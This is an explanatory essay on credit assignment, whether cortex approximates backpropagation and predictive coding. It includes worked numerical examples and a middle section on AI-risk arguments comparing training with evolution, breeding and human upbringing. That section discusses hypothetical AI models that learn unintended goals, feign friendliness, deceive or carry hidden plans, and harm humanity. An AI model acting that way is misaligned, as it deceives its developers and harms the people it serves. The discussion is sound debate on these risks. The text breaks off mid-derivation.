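# Whether brains approximate backpropagation, and what that means for comparing AI training with evolution and human learning

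## Credit assignment in networks, brains and evolution

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which internal parts of a system caused an error or a success, so that the right ones change. Any system that learns by adjusting many parts at once has to solve it. In artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, engineers solve it with backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to every connection that contributed to it. Neuroscientists have argued since the late 1980s about whether the cortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, does anything similar. Evolution has a version of the problem too, because an animal carries thousands of genes and the number of descendants it leaves is feedback on all of them together.

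*Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, by Whittington and Bogacz, gives the example of a child who names a letter wrong while learning the alphabet. The fault may lie in connections in the visual areas, the speech areas, the areas between them, or several of these at once. A parent can supply the right sound, but that doesn't show which connections caused the error.

### Weights, errors and gradients

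A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every input by the weight of that connection, adds up the results, usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, and passes the output on. Weights correspond roughly to the strengths of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. A network stores what it learns in its weights, and the procedure that changes them in response to experience is called the learning rule.

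To tell a good change from a bad one, the engineer picks a measure of error called the loss, a single number that grows as the network's outputs get further from the target outputs. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* describes the loss as a landscape of hills and valleys in which each possible setting of the weights is a location. The gradient is the list of slopes at that location, one per weight. Each slope is how fast the loss rises if that weight increases and the others stay fixed. Gradient descent moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The size of the step depends on a number called the learning rate.

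Finding the slopes is the hard part. One could nudge a single weight, rerun the network, note the change in loss, put the weight back and go on to the next, but a network with a billion weights would then need a billion reruns for a single step. Backpropagation gets every slope from one pass forwards and one pass backwards. In the forward pass the network produces its output. In the backward pass each output unit receives an error term, its target minus its actual output. A unit further back receives an error term built from those of the units it feeds: multiply each of their error terms by the strength of the connection leading there, add up the products, and scale the sum by the slope of the unit's own response curve. Each weight then changes by

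learning rate × activity of the sending unit × error term of the receiving unit.

Backpropagation saves computation by reusing each unit's error term for every weight that leads into the unit. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors*, stressed a different advantage, which is that the method can create useful new features in the hidden layers, unlike earlier, simpler training procedures.

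### The bear at the river

An example in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the procedure and one of its weaknesses. A bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. This time it smells salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because it has injured its ears.

An input x = 1 represents the sight of the river. It drives one hidden unit, h = w·x, which predicts the sound as a·h and the smell as b·h. All three weights start at 1, and there is no response curve. The bear therefore predicts sound 1 and smell 1, while the targets are sound 0 and smell 1. The loss is half the sum of the squared differences between output and target, which is 0.5.

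The backward pass starts with the output units' error terms, which are 0 − 1 = −1 for sound and 1 − 1 = 0 for smell. The hidden unit's error term is a·(−1) + b·0 = −1. The weights w and a should therefore both fall, and b should stay the same. The gradient of the loss points uphill, so it has the opposite sign and is (1, 1, 0) for (w, a, b). With a learning rate of 0.5, w and a each drop to 0.5. The next time the bear comes to the river, the hidden unit's activity is 0.5, the predicted sound is 0.25 and the predicted smell is 0.5.

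The step reduced the loss from 0.5 to about 0.16, but it also halved the smell prediction, which had been exactly right. This happened because w lies on the path to both predictions. Each slope describes the effect of changing one weight while the others stay fixed, so the step adjusts w and a as if each were responsible for the whole error. Setting a to 0 and leaving the other weights alone would have made both predictions perfect. A smaller step doesn't help much. At any learning rate r, the sound prediction drops to (1 − r)² and the smell prediction to 1 − r, so for small steps the smell prediction falls about half as much as the sound prediction.

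| | w | a | b | sound | smell | loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | | | | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Before learning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After one step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| After two steps | 0.69 | 0.44 | 1.13 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.07 |

Further visits to the river repair the damage, as the last row shows. Song and colleagues object that an animal may have to act on its predictions before the repair is complete, and a bear that has partly forgotten the salmon may miss a meal. They relate the effect to catastrophic interference, the tendency of networks to lose old associations while learning new ones, and propose that brains avoid it by letting their activity settle before changing any synapse. A network with three weights can't show how much the effect matters in a large network learning from many varied examples.

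### One number or many

The backward pass gave the hidden unit an error of −1, sound −1 and smell 0. These separate errors make up a vector teaching signal, which pushes each neuron individually to become more or less active. A scalar teaching signal is a single number, such as a reward, that reaches all neurons alike. *Frozen algorithms* (Raman and O'Leary, 2021) compares the scalar kind to a tennis coach who only marks each serve out of ten. A player given a six doesn't know whether to hit harder or keep their head up. Feedback on each aspect of the serve would be a vector.

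A network can still learn from a single number, the loss, by trial and error. It changes all its weights at random by a small amount, keeps the change if the loss falls, and reverses it if not. Suppose that at the river w goes up by 0.1, a goes down by 0.2 and b goes down by 0.1. The predictions become 0.88 for sound and 0.99 for smell, and the loss drops from 0.5 to about 0.39, so the rule keeps all three changes. The increase in w was a mistake, because the gradient calls for a smaller w. The rule kept it because a happened to move in the right direction at the same time.

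The inefficiency of learning by random weight changes is a minor problem with three weights but a crippling one with millions, and a calculation by Raman and O'Leary shows why. If a random change to N weights is kept when it helps and reversed in sign when it hurts, the average cosine of the angle between the change and the direction of steepest descent is about √(2/(πN)), where 1 would be perfect alignment. This is about 0.08 for a hundred weights and 0.0008 for a million. Nearly all of each change is therefore in directions unrelated to the task, and random changes to a partly trained network tend to do harm.

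By the same calculation, learning slows as the network grows. Suppose the loss surface stays equally steep and curved on average. Only about 1/√N of each step's length is in the useful direction, and the harm from random movement grows with the square of the step's length, so the rule has to shorten its steps by a factor of √N to keep the harm below the gain. The gain per trial then shrinks like 1/N, and a network a thousand times larger needs roughly a thousand times as many trials.

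Whittington and Bogacz report that models in which a global chemical signal carries the error learn slowly and do not scale with network size. According to *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, the performance of REINFORCE, a standard method of learning from reward alone, decays rapidly as the number of neurons, the size of the stimulus and the delay before the reward increase. Natural selection relies on similarly coarse feedback, but a large population tests many variations in parallel.

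Even so, a brain may not need exact error terms. Raman and O'Leary point out that a learning rule that aligns poorly with the gradient can still work well in a large network, provided the alignment doesn't get worse as the network grows. In that case, extra neurons that look redundant can speed up learning. It therefore matters how a proposed biological rule's accuracy changes with network size, and a good result in a small simulation is weak evidence of that.

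### Why cortex cannot run the textbook algorithm

Crick (1989), in *The recent excitement about neural networks*, judged most neural nets of the day unrealistic in important respects and wrote that "it is unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation." The objections have been refined since then, but they are recognisably the same.

In the river example, the hidden unit's error term was a times the sound error plus b times the smell error. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) explains that backpropagation assigns blame by multiplying errors with all the synaptic weights on a neuron's axon (its output fibre) and further downstream. But a and b are strengths of synapses on other neurons, and the hidden neuron has no access to them. Chemical synapses, the usual kind, carry signals one way, so the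 cortex would need a second set of connections running backwards, with strengths that match the forward ones and keep matching them as learning proceeds. If a falls from 1 to 0.5, the matching backward weight has to fall too. This is the weight transport problem. Whittington and Bogacz note that neurons in the cortex connect in both directions more often than chance would predict, but not always, and where they do, the two strengths would still need some way to become equal. Lillicrap and colleagues found that simulated networks can learn even when the backward weights are random, which considerably weakens the objection.

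A brain using backpropagation would also have to deliver the errors to its synapses. A synapse changes in response to what is physically present at it, mainly the activity of the two neurons it joins. In a conventional artificial network, an external program computes the error terms and applies them. A brain has no such program, so some cells or currents have to carry the errors to the right places. They also have to convey each error's sign. The sound unit's −1 means "less active" and a +1 would mean "more active", but a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* also points out that real neurons tend to be either excitatory or inhibitory, not both. A dip below a resting rate could represent a negative error, or one cell could signal positive errors and another negative ones. Either way, the signal has to reach the neuron without getting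 mixed up with the input that drives its ordinary activity.

Backpropagation also poses a timing problem, because it alternates between a forward phase and a backward phase that needs the forward phase's results. *Towards Biologically Plausible Deep Learning* (2015) lists the precise clock this would require as one of its six difficulties. Animals also keep receiving sensory input while they learn. Betti and Gori (2019), in *Backprop Diffusion is Biologically Plausible*, argue that the difficulty comes from assuming that neurons respond instantly. They show that if each neuron has a delay, the same equation describes waves passing forwards and backwards at once. These waves approximate the gradient well as long as the input doesn't change too fast for the depth of the network. This is a real restriction for animals that must respond quickly to changing surroundings.

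Timing also raises a problem of memory. To change w by the right amount, the synapse needs to combine the hidden unit's error with the input that was present when the bear made its prediction, so some trace of that input must last until the error arrives. The wait is short for one glance at a river but longer for speech or a chase, and the cortex is full of loops in which activity feeds back on itself. Engineers handle loops with backpropagation through time, which unrolls the network into a separate copy for every moment and sends errors back through all the copies. This requires storing the activity of every unit at every moment. *Three factor delay learning rules for spiking neural networks* notes that no weight can change until the whole sequence has ended, and that the memory needed grows in proportion to the sequence's length. *Brain-inspired Computational Intelligence via Predictive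 Coding* (2023) argues that this stored history makes the algorithm even less biologically plausible.

Real neurons also communicate in spikes, brief all-or-nothing pulses whose slope is not well defined. This problem looks less serious than it once did, since Whittington and Bogacz cite several ways of extending backpropagation to spiking neurons.

These objections all apply to the literal algorithm, and a looser version may escape them. Whittington and Bogacz even wrote that newer models overrule the thirty-year dogma that backpropagation is too complicated for a brain. Their evidence came from simulated circuits that use only local information and match ordinary networks on benchmarks such as recognising handwritten digits, an easy test. A more recent survey, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), reaches a less favourable conclusion, that learning rules which drop one of backpropagation's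 biologically implausible assumptions usually lose something in scale, performance, depth or generality.

Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, nevertheless think the hypothesis is the simplest one available. Researchers have recorded responses to mismatches between expected and actual stimuli in humans, monkeys, mice and birds. The paper argues that if the cortex has neurons that signal errors, it should use them fully, and that backpropagation appears to be the most efficient way to do so in a network of many areas. This is a good reason to look for a circuit that implements backpropagation, but weak evidence that one exists, because evolution often produces solutions that aren't optimal.

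### Following a gradient, computing one, and choosing what it measures

Much of the disagreement about brains and backpropagation comes from conflating three questions: whether the brain follows a gradient, whether it computes one the way backpropagation does, and what the objective is, meaning the quantity whose gradient is at issue.

Following a gradient is a weak requirement for a learning rule. Raman and O'Leary observe that any rule that improves performance by small changes must move the synapses against the gradient on average, even if it never calculates a gradient. In *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) prove a formal version of this. If the change g that a rule makes points even slightly in the direction of steepest descent y (y·g > 0), there is always a symmetric, positive definite matrix M with Mg = y. The change g is then steepest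 descent in a space where M defines distances, which is called natural gradient descent.

In the bear example, steepest descent is y = (−1, −1, 0), and the sensible repair, which lowers only a, is g = (0, −1, 0), 45 degrees away. The matrix M with rows (2, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) turns g into y, so the sensible repair also counts as gradient descent of this broader kind. The theorem requires changes that are small or continuous, and it allows temporary setbacks as long as performance improves over some stretch of time. Under such a broad definition, saying that the brain "does gradient descent" means only that it learns gradually. It is more informative to know how far the brain's changes stray from the steepest direction. Shoji and colleagues measure this by the least distortion M must introduce, which grows without limit as the angle approaches 90 degrees.

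The claim that brains compute gradients as backpropagation does is much stronger than the claim that their learning follows a gradient, because it specifies the mechanism. The trial-and-error rule follows the gradient noisily without a backward pass, and a network might also compute the same gradients by letting neighbouring units exchange signals until they settle. The obstacles that critics have listed since Crick count against textbook backpropagation but not against the weaker claim. Evidence for the weaker claim does not establish the stronger one either. When researchers trained macaques to recognise objects, gradient descent in a model predicted how neurons in a high-level visual area changed, but *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* cautions that gradient descent may not mirror the biological mechanism. Such a fit shows the outcome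 of learning, which several mechanisms could produce.

The objective is independent of the learning rule and the experience, and changing it alone can change what is learned. Suppose the bear's loss counted only the smell of salmon and ignored sound. Because the smell prediction was right, all three slopes would be zero and the bear would learn nothing from the silence. Max and colleagues make a similar point with their model circuit, which learns either to predict a stimulus from a label or to name the label from the stimulus, depending on which is the input and which is the target.

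It is often unclear what the target would be for a brain. *Towards Biologically Plausible Deep Learning* lists the missing source of targets as a separate difficulty. When a bear at the river predicts a sound or smell, its senses provide the target, which is the actual sound or smell. When the bear learns to catch salmon, nothing specifies what each muscle should have done, and the feedback is only whether it caught a fish.

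People who argue about AI risk care whether brains approximate backpropagation because they have few precedents for what a powerful training process produces. Some point to natural selection, which built humans who do not aim at reproductive fitness, as a warning that training may produce unintended goals. Others answer that the learning a person does in one lifetime is a closer match to training a network. How close depends on whether the cortex sends something like an error signal to each neuron or uses cruder signals. It also depends on what the cortex is learning to do, which we could not work out from its learning rule alone.

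## How evolution and human learning are used in arguments about AI

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superhuman AI built with current methods would have goals nobody chose, and would probably destroy humanity while pursuing them. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, and Soares is its president. Their argument that the goals would go wrong relies on comparing the training of a neural network to natural selection.

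### The evolution argument

Natural selection spreads genes that get more copies of themselves into later generations. Biologists measure this by inclusive genetic fitness, which counts an organism's own offspring plus the extra offspring its relatives have because of its help. Selection has favoured fitness for billions of years, yet hardly anyone wants to maximise it. People want sweet food, sex and company, which used to go along with having descendants, but technology has weakened that link. Ice cream contains more sugar and fat than is healthy, and contraception allows sex without children. People who use contraception know that it limits how many descendants they have, and they usually use it for that reason.

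AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains the analogy between evolution and AI training in the book's chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For". Selection shaped behaviour only indirectly. A liking for sweetness spread because it led our ancestors to energy-rich food, which helped them survive. Modern humans then invented sucralose, which satisfies the liking but contains no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from AI, because developers can only reward outward signs of a wish to help people, such as users' approval. A model with some other inner preference might earn that approval just as well. If it later had more power than in training, it might drug people to make them express happiness, or pursue something as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

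Yudkowsky also argues that nobody could predict the result, and illustrates this with aliens who study human evolution. The aliens might work out that humans would crave sugar, fat and salt, but they wouldn't predict ice cream. They might conclude instead that the ideal dish is bear fat with honey and salt flakes. By the same reasoning, a company could know exactly what it rewarded and still not know what its AI would want.

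In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, the pessimist cites evolution because it is our only example of an outer optimisation process that produced a general intelligence. A single case can show how one such process went wrong, but not how often they do, and it applies to AI only to the extent that the same mechanism operates in training.

### Pope's reply

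Alignment researcher Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that AI training works by a different mechanism from evolution. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI's abilities suddenly outgrow the methods that kept it safe.

The reply starts from the fact that selection acts on genes. Genes specify the brain's regions, its cell types, the rules by which its synapses change, and the reward circuits that reinforce whatever the animal has just done. Apart from some fixed circuits, such as those for heartbeat and simple reflexes, genes don't specify what an adult knows or values. Knowledge and values build up in the synapses over a lifetime and are lost at death.

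Human ancestors who ate sugar, fat and salt left more descendants, so genes for reward circuits that respond to those foods spread. When a child today eats ice cream, these circuits respond and the child becomes more inclined to seek it out, so the taste for ice cream comes from modern experience. Pope therefore counts ancestral and modern humans as two separate training runs of the same kind of learner, one with gazelles in the data and one with ice cream, and it is no surprise that they like different things. The usual account instead treats evolution on the savannah as training and life in the city as deployment, where human behaviour went off course.

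Gradient descent, by contrast, directly changes the weights, which store any knowledge and values the model has. For a neural network, the closest counterpart of the genome is the training code, which sets the layers, the loss and the learning rate.

Pope also argues that ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so evolution could not select reward circuits that would make them value it. Human values, by contrast, appear throughout a language model's training text, so the model can form a concept of them that training can build on. Pope's practical lesson from the ice cream example is that developers should not reward an AI for bad actions, though Pope admits this is hard when they use learned reward functions whose exact shape they don't know.

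I think the reply succeeds against the picture of training on the savannah and deployment in the city, but it moves the mismatch to the choice of reward. The child's learning worked properly: the circuits rewarded sweetness and the child came to want sweet things. But sweetness was only a stand-in for nourishment, and developers face the same gap whenever they choose a reward to stand in for what they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, they train a separate reward model on people's judgements and then use it to train the chatbot. This resembles genes building a reward circuit, although developers can inspect the result and revise it far faster than evolution could. The evolution argument therefore still works as a warning about choosing objectives, but it is much weaker as evidence that gradient descent will instil something other than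 what it rewards.

The point about concepts is also limited, because a model can have an accurate concept of its developers' goals without pursuing them, just as people who now understand evolutionary fitness still use contraception.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent is more direct than natural selection, and draw a pessimistic conclusion from this. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, describes both as optimisers that blindly adjust inner parameters until the outward behaviour fits. But natural selection gained only a handful of bits per generation, and the information it accumulated had to fit into about 3 billion letters of DNA, some 750 megabytes. Looking friendly helped our ancestors, and genes that built genuine friends were a simpler way to achieve this than genes that encoded a complete guide to lying. Gradient descent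 adjusts billions or trillions of weights on every batch of text, so a model has room for huge numbers of conversational patterns and less need to be friendly in order to look friendly.

Both sides argue from the fact that a more precise training method fits a model more closely to the reward. This is good if honesty earns more reward than a convincing imitation of it, and bad if it doesn't.

### How far evolution is from gradient descent

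Describing evolution as random search and gradient descent as moving downhill oversimplifies the difference between them, as the example of the bear at the river shows. Before learning, the network's weights w, a and b were all 1, the loss was 0.5 and the gradient was (1, 1, 0). Suppose there are eight mutant copies of the network, one for each combination of raising or lowering the three weights by 0.1.

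| Change in w | Change in a | Change in b | Loss saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.254 |
| +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.232 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.012 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.010 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.010 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.008 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.172 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.154 |

If we multiply each mutant's changes by how much they reduced the loss and average the eight results, we get (−0.0102, −0.0101, −0.0001), which is very nearly 0.01 × −(1, 1, 0). This is a step of gradient descent, made without anyone calculating a slope.

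A small mutation ε reduces the loss by about −ε·g, where g is the gradient. If this reduction is multiplied by ε and averaged over mutations that are independent in each weight, the cross terms cancel. The result is −σ²g, which points in the direction of gradient descent, where σ² is the variance of the mutations, here 0.01. The approximation improves as the mutations get smaller.

The mutations in the table are large enough for combinations of changes to matter. The best mutant lowers w and a but raises b. Its higher b makes up for its lower w and keeps the smell prediction at 0.99, so the bear hardly forgets the salmon. Slopes taken one weight at a time miss this benefit because it comes from the combination. Selecting whole mutants can pick up such combinations, whereas the average almost entirely loses them.

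Population genetics has had an equation of this form since the 1970s. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, points out that Russell Lande's equation for the evolution of measurable traits is literally gradient ascent:

Δz̄ = G ∇ln W̄

Here z̄ is the list of average trait values in a population, Δz̄ is the change in them over a generation, and W̄ is average fitness. The matrix G describes how much heritable variation each trait has and which traits vary together. If the three weights are the traits, fitness is e^(−loss), and the population clusters tightly around its average, then ∇ln W̄ is −(1, 1, 0). If each trait also has variance 0.01 and varies independently, the equation gives the step (−0.01, −0.01, 0), the same step the mutants gave.

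G can also turn the step away from the steepest direction. Suppose some genes raise or lower a and b together, giving them a covariance of 0.005. Selection on a now lowers b by 0.005, even though fitness has no slope in b. A trait with no heritable variation doesn't move, however useful a change would be. G is the inverse of the matrix M in Shoji and colleagues' theorem that any gradually improving learner follows some kind of gradient.

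Lande's equation accounts for sexual reproduction, because G includes only the variation that parents reliably pass on. It assumes that heritable variation follows a bell curve and that a trait's fitness doesn't depend on how common it is. To predict change over many generations, G must also stay roughly constant, or its changes must be tracked.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a similar result for networks. They changed all the weights of a single network by small random amounts with standard deviation σ. They kept every change that lowered the loss, and kept a change that raised it by ΔU with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the test is. As the changes shrink, the weights follow gradient descent with learning rate βσ²/2, plus random noise. If they reject every change that raises the loss, the average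 movement still follows the gradient, but its speed doesn't depend on the gradient's size.

The proof holds for any architecture. In a simulation, Whitelam and colleagues trained a network with 90 adjustable numbers to reproduce a sine wave. Individual runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, while the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it, with some discrepancy in the largest weights. The match got worse as the mutations got bigger. They note that more complicated schemes, in which members of a population exchange information or the network's structure mutates, don't correspond to simple gradient descent.

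Whitelam and colleagues' acceptance test comes from physics, where β is the inverse of temperature. Grimmer objects that nothing in population genetics corresponds to it, so the result is useful to engineers but not to evolutionary biologists. Grimmer's own proof starts from evolutionary theory. It divides a large asexual population with continuously varying traits into small groups. Each group moves up the fitness gradient at a rate set by its own variance, and this description is accurate as long as random drift has one particular size. Ordinary gradient descent validly simulates evolution if it includes noise of that size. Adam, a widely used refinement of gradient descent, needs both the noise and a small change to its momentum term.

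The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank unifies even more algorithms by writing natural selection, gradient descent and most other learning algorithms as a single equation with a force, a metric, a bias and a noise term. Grimmer objects that this classifies algorithms without showing which evolutionary process would carry them out.

Critics of the comparison don't dispute that small mutations and selection can follow a gradient. Some say this is almost inevitable, because if mutations are equally likely in every direction, the gradient is the only special direction, so the average step must follow it.

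Training and evolution also differ in their noise. Training estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so if the examples that push one weight up also push another up, the noise in the two weights is correlated. Mutations that change each weight independently don't produce this correlation.

Real evolution also departs from the assumptions. DNA comes in discrete letters, mutations are much more likely in some directions than others, an animal's fitness depends on what its rivals and predators are doing, and populations split into species. Simple proofs of the correspondence use one parent at a time and no recombination, the shuffling of genes between parents. But recombination can also strengthen the correspondence. With thorough mixing, each small mutation occurs in many genetic backgrounds and spreads or dies out based on its average effect, which is what a gradient measures.

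These objections rule out calling evolution and gradient descent the same process, but the mathematics still undermines the claim that only evolution is blind. As search methods, they differ mainly in efficiency. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman treats the two as so close that backpropagation is simply a vastly more efficient way to calculate the update that evolution approximates.

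None of this addresses Pope's argument, because the river example and Whitelam and colleagues' proof mutate a network's own weights, while in biological evolution, genes mutate. Even if evolution followed its gradient perfectly, that would be the gradient of fitness with respect to genes, and a few billion letters of DNA can't set the brain's hundred trillion or so synapses one by one.

### Genes design the learner, and life trains it

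Many participants therefore describe human development as two nested processes. In the outer one, selection adjusts the genome, which specifies a learner, and in the inner one, the learner adjusts its synapses in response to experience. Pope estimates that a brain making a conservative two updates per second makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while selection makes one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns passes to the next through culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. Pope uses this to explain why human abilities took off so suddenly. Lifetime learning had always been powerful, but its results were lost at death until culture could pass some of them on. AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, so they have no comparable untapped source of progress. The figures are guesses, but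 the argument requires only that the gap be enormous.

Researchers disagree about how much genes leave to learning within a lifetime. Replying to CuriousApe11's LessWrong post *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wrote that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, including its reward function, which then runs within a lifetime. He contrasted this with a school of thought, associated with the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, that gives lifetime learning a smaller role, and he placed Yudkowsky and Soares closer to that school. If that school is right, selection shaped human motives more directly than Pope allows, and the human taste for ice cream is a better example of how a trained system behaves in a new environment.

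A language model can pick up a new task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. In an alternative mapping, Buckman treats this as the counterpart of learning, and weight updates as the counterpart of evolution. On that reading, the evolution argument regains some force, because training is again the outer process that builds a learner. But a model's weights also store facts, languages and habits, which no genome does, and in that respect they look more like an adult's synapses. The comparison with synapses therefore fits better when asking where a model's values are stored, and the comparison with genes fits better when asking what a model brings to a conversation.

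### Breeders in place of nature

A revision of the evolution argument compares AI training with selective breeding. Developers decide what text a model reads and which behaviour earns a reward, much as people decided which wolves bred. Critics who favour this version say humans shouldn't be faulted for not wanting fitness in general, because selection only favoured traits that worked in the environments that existed. They think it makes more sense to ask how well an animal meets its breeders' standard.

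By that standard, dogs turned out well. Compared with wolves, they have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and they release a lot of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, when they see a human face. Many breeds rarely attack people unprompted, and the exceptions are mostly breeds that people selected for aggression. Gradient descent should work better than breeding because it adjusts every weight on each batch of examples, while breeders have to wait generations for a useful variation to appear.

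| Process | What it changes | Feedback on each part | What sets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genes | Coarse: survival and offspring of whole organisms | The environment |
| Selective breeding | Genes | Coarse: the breeder's choice of whole animals | The breeder |
| Learning in a lifetime | Synapses | Disputed | The senses and innate reward circuits |
| AI training | Weights | A slope for every weight | Developers, often through a learned reward model |

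Dog breeding is a better comparison for AI training than evolution is, because breeders choose which animals reproduce. The comparison also includes breeders' mistakes, since those who selected flat-faced dogs for their looks also got dogs that struggle to breathe. No dog has been able to outwit humanity, so dogs can't show whether friendliness produced by selection would last in an animal that could. One supporter of the comparison concedes that superintelligent dogs might replace us with better owners.

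### Two uses of human learning

Human learning is the obvious alternative to evolution as a source of lessons about AI, and optimists use it in two ways that are in tension.

One argument is that training resembles a human upbringing. Brains and language models both seem to learn largely by prediction, with a smaller amount of reinforcement to steer behaviour. Most children grow up with values that other people can live with, so a similar process has a fair chance of giving an AI decent values. Pope leans towards this view but claims little for the comparison, saying that being more informative than the comparison with evolution is a very low bar.

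*Human Values Are Contingent*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers can't simply raise an AI like a child. Our ancestors could predict other people by using their own brains as a template, and as a side effect we wince when someone drops a rock on their toe. An AI has no toes and no pain, and has to learn about humans from scratch as something unlike itself. Culture shaped human kindness too, but a different species would have reacted differently to the same history. This objection is about what the learner starts with, so it would hold even if the cortex and artificial networks used the same learning rules.

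The second use of the comparison is to argue that training is more precise than a human upbringing. People lie, cheat and bully, and sometimes their reward circuits make it feel good. Credit assignment in the brain may also be sloppy, so that a reward strengthens habits that had little to do with earning it. Gradient descent computes how each weight affected the loss, and developers choose what the loss measures, so human failings needn't carry over to AI. The strongest version of the argument is that training would remove an AI's hidden plan before the plan could do harm.

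If neuroscientists established that the cortex sends each neuron a good approximation of its error term, the first argument would be stronger, because children would be acquiring their values through a process close to the one that trains a network. The second argument would lose its main contrast. People would have precise credit assignment and still deceive one another, so precision alone would evidently not prevent deception.

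If the cortex instead turned out to rely on a few crude signals, human dishonesty might be a by-product of imprecise learning that networks don't share. But the decency of most adults would also come from a process less like AI training, so an optimist can't fully rely on both arguments given the same finding about the brain.

We can keep both arguments if the second rests on control over the reward. Parents can't rewire a child's reward circuits, but developers can decide to penalise cruelty every time they detect it, and this is true however the cortex learns. The second argument then depends entirely on whether developers can detect and reward the right things, and the evolution argument still had force on that point after Pope's reply.

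The conflict is a matter of degree as well. A cortex that followed the gradient only loosely would give each argument some support.

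## The view that predictive coding lets the cortex approximate backpropagation

Predictive coding is a theory in which each level of the cortex predicts the activity of another and learns from the prediction errors. Neuroscientists first used it to explain perception. Since 2017, some have used it to argue that the cortex could give each neuron its own error term, a vector teaching signal, without a separate backward pass.

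Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published the best-known predictive coding model in 1999. In their model of the visual cortex, feedback connections from a higher area carry predictions of the activity in the area below, and forward connections carry only the errors in those predictions. They trained a three-level network on thousands of patches from natural images and then showed it bars of different lengths. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to a short bar but stop responding when the bar gets longer, which neuroscientists call endstopping. The model's error units did the same. In natural images a short line is usually part of a longer one, so the higher level predicted long bars well and short bars badly. Endstopping appeared in 28 of 32 error units and vanished in 23 of those when Rao and Ballard disabled the feedback.

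Their network learned to describe images without a teacher. To learn a task with right answers, the network has to predict a result from a given cause. When a child learns letters, for example, areas that have already processed a letter's shape would predict activity in the auditory cortex, and the parent's voice would supply the correct sound.

### Values, errors and energy

A predictive coding network has value units and error units. A value unit holds the current estimate of some quantity, such as the strength of a smell. An error unit holds the difference between that estimate and a prediction computed from other units. The network's energy is half the sum of the squared errors, and both the units' activity and the synapses change to reduce this energy.

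In the river example, the input x, the hidden unit h and the weights w, a and b all start at 1, as before. The values for sound and smell are s and m. The errors and the energy are

e_h = h − w·x, e_s = s − a·h, e_m = m − b·h

E = ½(e_h² + e_s² + e_m²)

Until the bear listens and sniffs, s and m are free to move. The energy falls to zero when h, s and m all equal 1, the values an ordinary forward pass gives. *PotentialEP* (2026) proves in general that a network with only its input fixed settles into exactly the state of the forward pass.

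The bear's senses then fix s at 0 and m at 1. No value of h can now make all three errors zero, so h moves down the slope of the energy:

dh/dt = −e_h + a·e_s + b·e_m

Every term on the right is a signal from a neighbouring unit. The hidden unit's own error unit inhibits it, and the two output error units drive it through connections of strength a and b. The hidden unit stops moving when these signals balance, which happens when

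e_h = a·e_s + b·e_m

This is the formula the backward pass used for the hidden unit's error term. The network reached it by settling, with no external program to calculate and deliver errors.

### When the errors match

The formula is the same, but its inputs may differ. Backpropagation compares the target with the output of the first pass. As a predictive coding network settles, h changes, which changes the predictions a·h and b·h and so the output errors. The simplest remedy is to hold every prediction at its first-pass value until the activity has settled. The sound error then stays at 0 − 1 = −1 and the smell error at 1 − 1 = 0. The hidden unit falls from 1 to 0, which is 1 below its held prediction, so its error is −1, as in backpropagation.

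The same reasoning works for a layered network of any size. Let v_j be the value of unit j, f the response curve, f′ its slope, and W_ij the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i. Each unit's prediction is μ_i = Σ_j W_ij f(v_j), and its error is e_i = v_i − μ_i. Lowering the energy changes a hidden unit at the rate

dv_j/dt = −e_j + f′(v_j) Σ_i W_ij e_i

so at rest

e_j = f′(v_j) Σ_i W_ij e_i

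If v̂_j is the unit's activity in the first pass, backpropagation's error terms δ obey

δ_j = f′(v̂_j) Σ_i W_ij δ_i

Holding the predictions and the corresponding slopes at their first-pass values turns the first equation into the second. The output errors are then identical, so the errors one layer back are too, and so on back to the input.

Lowering the energy by changing a weight gives

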